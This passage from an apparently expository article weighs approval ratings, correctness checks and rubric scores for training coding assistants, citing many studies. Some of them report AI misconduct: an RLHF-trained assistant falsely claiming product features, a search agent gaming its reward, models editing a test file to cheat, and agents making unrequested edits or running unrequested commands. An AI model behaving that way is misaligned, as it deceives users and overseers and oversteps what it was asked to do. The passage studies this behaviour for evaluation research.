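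The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. If the people or reward model judging an answer can't tell whether it is right, training on their approval can produce persuasive but wrong answers. The experiment is weak evidence that this happens when they have the information they need to tell. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products.

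A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested a shopping assistant whose users could see each product's price but had to ask about its features. It compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. When the product lacked the feature a user wanted, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Another language model classified the replies, but classification errors probably don't explain so large a change. A correctness check could have caught these claims easily, because the experimenters had a table of each product's true features.

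For code, approval from someone who understands the task and has run the program deserves more trust than approval from someone who has only skimmed it. It also makes sense to collect approval only for answers that have passed the tests. Raters could still be misled about scope or clarity, but they would have fewer chances to reward a persuasive mistake.

### How much correctness leaves over

Even an honest rating adds little if correctness already explains most of what users value. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, provide some of the best evidence that it does. They recruited 49 professional programmers and analysed the ratings of 46. The programmers saw short Python problems from HumanEval, each with a correct reference solution and a suggestion from one of five models. They rated how useful each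 suggestion would be as a starting point, on a scale of 1 to 5 where 3 meant "somewhat useful".

| Suggestions | Rated 3 or higher | Rated below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the unit tests | 75 | 2 | 77 |
| Failed the unit tests | 90 | 123 | 213 |

Of the suggestions that passed, 97% were at least somewhat useful. If that held everywhere, developers would learn little more by asking people about answers that had passed.

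The second row is a problem for the same argument. Programmers found 42% of the failing suggestions at least somewhat useful, often because a small edit would fix them. Of the 165 suggestions they rated this way, 90 had failed the tests, so a developer who kept only passing code would have discarded more than half of them. Their usefulness ratings also correlated more strongly with their estimates of the effort needed to fix the code (r = 0.94) than with their judgements of its accuracy (r = 0.87).

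The 42% may be too high for ordinary use. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems where the tests disagreed with a measure of textual similarity, including some where failing code looked a lot like the reference solution, so near misses were probably over-represented. The sample also favoured passing code that looked unlike the reference solution, which makes the 3% more impressive.

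A supporter of checks can add that a developer doesn't need approval ratings to measure how useful failing code is. Dibia and colleagues gave failing code partial credit for how closely it matched a reference solution, and the score's correlation with usefulness rose from about 0.62 for the tests alone to 0.70. That method needs a reference solution, which is available in a benchmark but not when a user asks for something new.

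The bigger limitation is that the study could hardly have detected the qualities at issue. "Somewhat useful" is a low standard, and both the short patch and the rewrite from the date example might meet it. The suggestions were also short standalone functions, with no surrounding code to over-edit and no conversation in which to ask a question. The study shows that passing code is rarely useless as a starting point, but not that two passing answers are equally useful.

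*Beyond Pass@k: Developing Human-Centric Evaluation Metrics for AI Pair Programmers* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, seems to address this gap. It introduces a composite score for code that combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review. Across six model families, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1. Taken at face value, pass@1 predicts about 85% of the variation in the score, which leaves little for other factors to explain.

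But the correlation is between the averages of six models, not between scores for individual answers. With only six points, a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.43 to 0.99.

A high correlation between averages can also hide large differences between answers. Suppose three models pass 40%, 60% and 80% of their tasks, and their passing code averages 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 for readability. The correlation across the models is perfect, yet half of each model's passing answers might score two points above its average and the other half two points below. A developer could safely use pass@1 to choose among the three models, but the tests wouldn't show which of two passing answers from the same model is more readable.

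Other results in the same paper suggest that code can become more readable without becoming more correct. Fine-tuning a model on pairs of answers ranked by the composite score raised that score by 16 points, while pass@1 fell by only 0.010. In a study with people, code optimised for the composite score took 28% less time to review, and reviewers' defect detection rate rose by 15 percentage points. These changes made the code more useful, but nearly all of the improvement would not have shown up in pass@1. The results support measuring readability and ease of review, but a developer could do that without asking anyone for a thumbs-up.

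### When the tests are wrong

The argument so far assumes that correctness checks are accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software projects and hidden tests check the results. The audit estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding serious faults in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and it withdrew that recommendation.

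An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in their original code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five software engineers looked at each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. Neither review covered the tasks the filter did not flag, so there may be more broken tasks.

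Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. In the date example, such a test would fail the short patch because it didn't give a new function the name the tester had in mind. Some requests left out a requirement that the tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers identified this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

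The best reported pass rate on these tasks was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A pass on a broken task may still be a right answer, but it is weak evidence of one. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports a significant gap between passing tests and being a valid repair, across several leading methods for fixing bugs automatically.

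A faulty check gives the same wrong verdict every time, so its consistency becomes a disadvantage in training. Verma warns that models can game even verifiable rewards. He trained a search agent with a reward for the overlap between its answer and the known answer, and it learned to make pointless searches because the reward didn't penalize them. He rates the gap between check and goal as low for mathematics, low to medium for code, and high for tasks such as filling in web forms, where a model can earn rewards for intermediate steps without finishing.

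The best reply is that developers can repair a flawed check. They can read the test, delete the requirement that nobody asked for, and rescore every old answer. If voters prefer padded answers, developers can adjust for length, but they can't tell how much the padding influenced each vote.

Someone still has to notice that the test is wrong. OpenAI's engineers read the request, the tests and the reference solution, and decided what a reasonable person would have expected. Their judgement was slower and better informed than a thumbs-up, and it was about the test instead of the answer, but a unit test could not have replaced it.

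## The case for scoring each quality separately

A third position in the dispute over approval is that developers should name clarity, scope and tone as separate qualities and score each one, rather than rely on a rating that mixes them together. Its supporters accept that these qualities matter and that correctness checks miss them, but they deny premise 4 of the case for approval, that no other signal records these qualities as well as approval does. They build on the fact that people who rate an assistant's answer usually have a vague question to answer, whereas the engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro had a narrow one about each test.

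### Scoring with a rubric

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, comes with rubrics written by physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used it to audit the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The scoring works as follows:

1. Physicians list what a good answer to a particular conversation should contain and what it should avoid, and give each item between −10 and 10 points. One criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.
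2. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
3. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the total of the positive points.

Here is an invented rubric of the same kind for the date example. It assumes the rewrite is a complete file with no explanation.

| Criterion | Points | Short patch | Rewrite | Curt patch | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
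| Stops the crash on slashed dates | +8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why the function crashed | +4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Makes clear where the new code goes | +3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Asks or states whether the day comes first | +5 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changes code unrelated to the crash | −5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Addresses the user dismissively | −2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total | | 15 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
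| Score (total ÷ 20) | | 75% | 30% | 30% | 25% |

The rewrite and the curt patch tie at 30%, but a developer can see that the rewrite went too far and the patch was rude and hard to apply.

HealthBench also groups its criteria into categories, so evaluators can report a score for each. Google's summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 64.7% for communication quality, 54.2% for accuracy, 32.3% for context awareness and 21.6% for completeness. They scored fairly well on communication but left out much of what the physicians wanted, which is more useful to know than the overall score. However, physicians wrote the communication criteria and no patients took part, so we don't know how well patients would have understood the summaries.

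The separate scores are only as good as the criteria. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), the instructions for writing criteria require each one to have a yes/no answer, measure one thing, avoid overlap with the others and fit the particular conversation. Two overlapping criteria that both reward a clear explanation would count clarity twice.

### How well a model applies the rubric

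Physicians wrote the criteria, but a model decides whether each answer meets them. OpenAI used macro-F1 to compare the model's decisions with physicians' own. For each verdict, an F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the cases deserving that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in the check as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

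GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians scored 0.709 in OpenAI's check. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, slightly higher than the 0.681 for agreement between physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Disagreement rose to 30.0% in conversations that test whether the assistant asks for missing context, so clarifying questions are among the hardest qualities to score reliably. Physicians also disagreed more when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded (28.0%, against 13.2% where nothing was uncertain), but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could reduce some of this disagreement by writing fuller test conversations, though missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

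Later checks gave mixed results. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that its best grader scored 0.851 against labels that settled two physicians' disagreements, while the physicians scored 0.756 against each other. On a set of overlapping English cases, however, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728. When the Japanese project graded the same answers three times, any two runs agreed on 92–94% of the criteria, whereas a unit test should give the same result every time.

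Scoring each quality separately seems to help the grader. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.54 between physicians' scores and those of a model that graded criterion by criterion. For a model that gave one overall judgement, the correlation was 0.26, which was not statistically significant. This supports separate scoring over a model's overall verdict, but the comparison didn't include a user's overall verdict.

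### Yes/no criteria from written feedback

Asking physicians to write a rubric for every conversation is expensive. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found a cheaper source of criteria in comments that people had already written about answers. They started with about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers and up to three people's comments on each answer. A language model turned the comments into principles with yes/no verdicts, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each verdict.

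The team dropped principles whose quotation didn't match the comment and those that an answer only partly satisfied. They then kept a principle only if everyone who had commented on the answer made a similar point. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging matches. The most common themes were clarity, accuracy and relevance. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle 88.9% of the time.

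The team then trained a reward model to answer "yes" or "no" when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the reward is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the two are equally likely, the reward is zero. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one can score the same answer separately for clarity, accuracy, and any other quality a developer can name.

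Wang and colleagues compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on choices between the same answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model can recognise correct answers. The team built PrincipleBench to test other qualities too, using 487 pairs of answers on which three people had agreed. The figures are percentages.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Clarity items in PrincipleBench |
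|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | 84.4 |
| Yes/no principles | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Yes/no principles, with reasoning first | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

The yes/no model gained most on correctness, which isn't the quality that approval's critics and defenders disagree about. It led by only 2.1 points on PrincipleBench. The clarity scores are all consistent with a test set of 32 items, and if that is the size, the gap between 84.4 and 90.6 is two answers.

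Part of its advantage also came from the researchers choosing the principle that best suited each part of a benchmark. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, only two points above the Bradley-Terry model. Tailoring the principle is legitimate because the method is designed for it, but a developer has to know which quality matters for which request.

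Finally, the team used the reasoning version to train a language model, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry reward model. On WildBench it rose from 67.6 to 70.3, while Bradley-Terry training left it almost unchanged at 67.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Bradley-Terry model couldn't reason before scoring. And because the judges were language models, we can't be sure users would notice the improvement, as with Yin and colleagues' results.

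### Human demonstrations with a correctness check

Another way to preserve the missing qualities is to show the model work that already has them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a correctness check with examples of human work. They trained two models together. One, the generator, writes answers. The other, the discriminator, sees a mixture of human and generated work and estimates the probability that a person produced each piece. The generator's reward is

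reward = (1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails) × probability that a person produced it

Suppose that 95% of human bug fixes are small edits and 5% are rewrites, while the generator produces 20% small edits and 80% rewrites. An ideal discriminator that saw equal numbers of human and generated fixes would give a small edit a probability of being human of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 0.83, and a rewrite 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or 0.06. A small edit that passes therefore gets about fourteen times as much reward as a rewrite that passes. As the generator produces more small edits, both probabilities move towards 0.5 and the pressure to make small edits fades.

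Multiplying also fixes a weakness of adding up points. Under the invented rubric, a patch that still crashed could earn 12 points for a good explanation, clear placement and a note about the date order. Its score would be 60%, twice that of the curt patch that works, whereas Damani and colleagues' formula would give it zero.

They tried the method on three tasks. For bug fixing, they used 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with a human correction. The share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with RLVR alone, and the edits closely matched the human corrections in size. The model trained with RLVR alone tended to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was prompted not to.

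On a short-story task, the model's win rate against human stories, as scored by a model judge, rose from 2% to 22%. Stories from a model trained only on a judge's verdicts won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. The last task was an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could cheat by editing the test file. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and cheating increased briefly during training before falling to around 1%. A model trained first to imitate the demonstrations and then on the check cheated more than 96% of the time.

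The bug-fixing result is good evidence that developers can preserve at least one quality, small edits, without asking anyone for a rating, but it doesn't extend easily to the others. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the corrected program, but no explanation to the user, so it couldn't improve an explanation's clarity or tone. The discriminator also rewards work for resembling what people usually do. If most programmers explain their fixes badly, a model trained on their explanations will learn to explain badly too.

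The other two tasks also relied on approval or machine-made substitutes. The researchers picked the human stories by their Reddit scores, which are approval ratings, and used a model's preference to check stories. Another language model wrote the demonstrations for the arithmetic task. The researchers also had to choose the discriminator's input. When given whole stories, it relied on their length, so they gave it summaries of features such as plot, style and tone.

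### Choosing the list and the weights

With all these methods, a developer still has to decide what counts and how much. In the date example, cutting the penalty for unrelated changes from 5 points to 3 raises the rewrite's score from 30% to 40%, above the curt patch's. The rubric provides no basis for choosing between these penalties. A user who has to review the changes by hand might want the larger one.

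A rubric also misses whatever its writers didn't think of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how much this matters in medicine. They had a model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose, into each of a set of answers from a language model, without showing it the rubric. Clinicians who reviewed a sample said in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change a diagnosis or a patient's management. Yet on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the most common result was no change in score. On HealthBench, the original answer beat the damaged one 59.9% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, compared with 50% for guessing.

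Adding a general criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" is an obvious remedy, but general criteria separated good answers from damaged ones less well than specific ones did (54% against 61% on the same measure). They also leave more to the grader's judgment, and a criterion like "the answer is helpful" would amount to an overall rating. Some specific criteria can be checked automatically, such as whether code follows a formatting instruction or how many unneeded edits were made, but somebody still has to think of them.

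An overall rating has an advantage here because a user can react to a fault that nobody predicted, but only if the user notices it. Most patients would miss a wrong dose, so the errors Farrow and colleagues report are not a good argument for approval. An explanation that the reader stops following halfway through is a better one, because the reader notices the problem before anyone else does.

Model graders have their own biases. Wang and colleagues tested one that compares two answers side by side. It picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Their own model avoids this order effect by scoring answers one at a time. However, its reasoning version did worse on PrincipleBench than the plain version, as the table shows. They suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because they learn mostly from problems with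 right answers. If so, that is a problem for developers who use these models to measure qualities other than correctness.

Longer summaries also scored slightly higher in Agnoli and colleagues' audit (a correlation of 0.14). That may be fair, since a longer answer can cover more of what physicians asked for. But training on these scores could encourage padding, as votes do. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

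### Recovering the list from votes

Supporters of separate scoring can reply that developers can use existing approval data to work out what belongs on the list, rather than guessing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) used a language model to condense people's choices into written principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more statistical method, which finds features in three steps.

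First, they turn each of the two answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. Second, a language model looks at five pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to new pairs, and the researchers discard any feature whose description doesn't fit. Third, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

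P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The weight β shows how much the feature counts for or against an answer, and the length term keeps the effect of an answer's length out of β.

These features predict much of what people chose when comparing answers, even though people never had to name them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 over seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, people also wrote down their reasons. At least one of the features active in a pair of answers matched the stated reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

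The weights vary a lot between datasets:

| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, a set of choices between assistant answers | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
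| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

A developer could not copy these weights directly into a rubric. Many of the refusals that Arena voters disliked were correct refusals of toxic requests. The sustainability result seems to reflect answers that raised the subject where it wasn't relevant, rather than voters' hostility to the environment. The weights are also correlations, so a feature may only accompany what people cared about.

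Once a feature has a name, a developer can act on it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena votes in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, then retrained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. With only an overall rating, a developer can't remove the preference for unsafe answers while keeping the preference for clear ones.

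This method also misses features that didn't vary among the answers people compared. For example, we learn nothing about politeness from votes between four equally polite answers. Movva and colleagues also removed requests with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, so their results don't show why someone would prefer one working patch to another.

These methods replace the thumbs-up as what developers optimise, but most still rely on approval somewhere. RLBFF starts from people's opinions of answers and requires them to give reasons. Movva and colleagues' method needs thousands of choices before it can name any qualities, and about a third of what the reward model could predict remained unnamed. That third may include biases that developers would want to remove and qualities that nobody has yet described. HealthBench comes closest to being independent of approval because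 its criteria came from physicians' expertise, but it therefore records what physicians think patients need.

A sensible compromise is to survey users' approval occasionally to learn what they care about, as PARADISE did with satisfaction ratings, and to use separate scores for everyday training and testing. Developers would have to repeat the survey as assistants and their users changed, and they would need evidence other than votes to decide how much weight each score gets. Arena voters like headings and bold text, but only a measure of usefulness, such as whether readers found what they needed faster, could show whether formatting should raise a response's score.

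## Scope and usable form in answers that pass

The maintainers of a software project have a practical reason to care about more than test results, because they have to keep working with any code they accept. Contributors usually propose a change as a pull request, which shows every altered line, and the maintainers either merge it or ask for changes. If they turn down many patches that pass the tests, the tests don't measure something that matters to at least one kind of user.

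### Would maintainers merge a passing patch?

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. For the study, four active maintainers from three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on problems reported in such projects. The three projects supply 95 of those tasks.

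The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as usual, and METR didn't tell them which ones people had written. They couldn't run the automatic checks that normally accompany a pull request, so METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review a little more lenient toward the AI patches.

To see how consistent the reviews were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but they saw some value in the rest, since they rated the human patches on average as 90% of the way to being mergeable. A single yes-or-no verdict is evidently noisy even from an expert, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

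Averaged over the five models METR studied, the share of patches that maintainers would accept was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Adjusting for noise raised the acceptance rate and narrowed the gap to 24.2 points. METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which are in the projects' public history. In that case, the 68% baseline is too high and the true gap is smaller. The adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points on scikit-learn to 43.1 on pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the large gap there reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

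A reviewer might reject a nearly finished patch over a detail, so METR tried a looser standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, and its successors may do better.

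### Weak tests and poor code

A maintainer's rejection of a patch supports the case for using approval only if no test could have caught the same fault. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and METR sorted the reasons into three main categories. "Core functionality" means that the patch had bugs or didn't solve the problem, "breaks other code" means that it damaged unrelated code, and "code quality" means that the code was, for example, verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions.

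Only the code quality rejections can reveal problems that tests can't detect. The other rejections were for faults that the tests didn't check for, like the ambiguous date that the three unit tests missed in the example. Those faults are a reason to write better tests, as are the errors that OpenAI found in benchmark tests.

Both kinds of rejection were common, and press reports emphasised different ones. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for basic functional errors. LeadDev's *AI generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that newer models mostly no longer make those errors. METR's account reconciles the two. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only about code quality, whereas the older model had failed the tests. As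 models make fewer functional errors, quality should account for more of what the tests miss.

Automatic tools can also catch some poor code. Many projects run a linter, a program that flags code that breaks formatting or style rules, but METR's maintainers had to review without one. An earlier, smaller study by METR (2025) scored linting and formatting separately from missing tests, missing documentation and other quality problems. A reviewer's judgement is hardest to replace in the last category, which includes code that works but is brittle or hard to read.

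METR's controlled review is easier to interpret than maintainers' decisions in practice, because maintainers often leave patches unmerged for reasons other than quality. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), two of the researchers read the discussions of 306 pull requests in which agents had proposed fixes. The most common reason for rejection was that the fix was no longer relevant, and 17.3% of the pull requests had been inactive for a long time.

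*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and attributed 22% of the rejections to the code itself. Another 4% were for unwanted features, a category that includes excessive or unnecessary changes. This suggests maintainers seldom reject a patch just because it does too much. But they may ask the contributor to trim it instead, or put off reviewing a large patch until it goes stale.

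METR's maintainers were experts who knew the project and read the changes, and METR paid a bonus to those whose reviews their peers considered good. Their verdicts are strong evidence that passing patches differ in important ways, some of which tests miss. They are much weaker evidence about whether ordinary users' ratings respond to the same differences. The maintainers also judged usefulness without observing it, because the merges were hypothetical and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards.

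### Undoing a patch block by block

None of METR's categories isolates scope. A developer could measure scope by counting changed lines, but Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, show that line counts are misleading. They analysed 7,660 passing patches by 18 models. Most were for SWE-bench Verified, and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Their method works as follows:

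1. Split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
2. Undo one block, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the benchmark's tests.
3. If a test now fails, count the block as needed. If they all still pass, count it as unneeded.
4. Restore the block and repeat for the others. The share of blocks that were needed is the patch's necessity.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function that crashes on an empty date when it should return nothing. An imaginary agent fixes the crash, but also adds a type check and a debugging message and renames a variable. Of these four changes, only the fix makes the test fail when undone, so the patch has a necessity of 25%.

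On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who originally fixed the problems. Most of the extra edits were not code, so this ratio alone is not evidence of severe over-editing. Goel and colleagues count as extra all edits to test files and any other blocks that the benchmark's tests didn't need. Of these edits, 61% were tests, 13% were documentation and 21% were code. When they counted only code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developers.

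The tests that agents added were often worth having. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files. A maintainer might welcome these tests, but someone who asked for a quick fix to a private script might not want to read them, so line count alone doesn't show whether the user would want the additions.

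DeepSWE gives a less favourable picture. Its tasks mostly ask for new features, and 58% of the extra edits there were code.

Most of the code that agents wrote on SWE-bench Verified was needed. Average necessity was 88.7% for the agents' code and 86.4% for the developers' code. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. But a reviewer can't safely skip the unneeded blocks. Goel and colleagues ran further checks on them and found that 89% changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on some input that the tests didn't cover.

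A model's pass rate is a poor guide to how much unneeded code it writes. On SWE-bench Verified, the Spearman correlation between the share of tasks a model solved and the necessity of its code was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1, when one reverses the other, to 1, when they are identical. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23.

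On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to write more unneeded code. The exact figure is uncertain because the comparison included only 17 models. Still, a developer who chose a model by pass rate alone could easily get one that over-edits. So the close link between pass@1 and the composite readability score, even if real, doesn't extend to scope.

The method can miss unneeded changes when they sit next to needed ones, as the rewrite in the date example shows. If the rewrite's fifty changed lines fall into five separate blocks and only one deals with slashed dates, the rewrite's necessity is 20%. If the same fifty lines sit next to one another, they form a single block, and undoing it brings back the crash, so the necessity is 100%, the same as for the short patch. Undoing blocks one at a time can also mislead when they depend on one another. If two blocks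 each prevent the crash on their own, undoing either leaves the tests passing, and the method classifies both as unneeded even though the patch must keep one of them.

### Whose patch is the standard?

The comparison with developers reverses when Goel and colleagues use a stricter standard for calling code unneeded. The benchmark's tests have gaps, and a third of the code blocks in the developers' own patches aren't needed to pass them. Some of that code presumably does something the developers intended but the tests don't check.

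To find such code, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that call the changed part of the program and print the results. They ran these scripts on three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the block being tested, and one with the developer's patch. If the developer's version behaved like the version with the agent's full patch, they reclassified the block as needed. If it behaved like the version without the block, they treated the block as an unrequested change.

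The same procedure was applied to the developers' patches. In that case, the full patch is the developer's patch, so any block that visibly changes the program's behaviour passes automatically. An agent's block passes only if it changes the behaviour in the way the developer chose. The procedure reclassified 84% of the developers' apparently unneeded blocks and 35% of the agents', even though about the same proportion of each changed the program's behaviour.

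| A block of code counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| Undoing it makes a test fail or removes behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| Undoing it makes a test fail or changes behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

The agents look slightly better than developers by the first and third standards and worse by the second. They look worse there mainly because the second standard treats one developer's solution as what everyone should have done, so the reversal is not evidence that the agents' code was worse than the first comparison suggested.

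The second standard is defensible because the project accepted the developer's patch, and the maintainers didn't ask for behaviour beyond it. But an agent may also handle an input that the developer overlooked. If a patch for the date example also accepted dates like 3 April 2025, the code for handling them would be unneeded under the second standard and needed under the third. Whether adding it was over-editing depends on whether the user wanted it.

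### What users correct

Real sessions can show what users wanted, because people tell a coding agent when it goes wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from developers who agreed to publish their logs. It links the agents' work to the code that the developers eventually saved, or committed, to their projects.

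In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues distinguish corrections, where the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information, from rejections of its work and reports that something is broken. The figure rises to 50.2% if we include cases where users interrupted the agent before it finished. In one interrupted session, the user asked for an edit to a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands.

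The 46% combines functional failures, which better tests might catch, with disagreements about how to do the work, so it is not a rate of over-editing. Language models assigned the labels, though Baumann and colleagues first compared the models' labels with human annotations. Pushback reached 74% in prompts about the visual interface of websites and apps, one of the two highest rates for any topic. This suggests that users were reacting to qualities that are hard to test, because a test can confirm that a button works more easily than that the page looks right.

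Sessions could succeed despite frequent corrections. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Two people who rated a sample of 100 sessions gave similar scores. A user could therefore correct an agent many times and still give the whole session a good rating, and that rating would hide most of the problems with scope and form.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code people used. About 59% of agent-written lines ended up in a commit, and people deleted about 30% before committing. In a manual check of 100 deleted passages, 92 didn't reappear in the commit in any form. The true share of wasted work is probably higher, because developers who abandoned a session would not have committed its log.

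Whether users keep code is close to a direct measure of its usefulness, but people may keep code that they haven't read carefully. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65% of its lines, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. An automatic scanner found that the mostly automated commits also introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared ones. So users may have kept more of the agent's code because they checked it less, rather than because it was better.

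### Edits that nobody requested

An agent can also exceed its scope by acting when the user only wanted an answer. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested this by cutting off 100 SWE-chat sessions partway and having a language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow. The model that played the user then checked whether the agent had edited, created or deleted any files.

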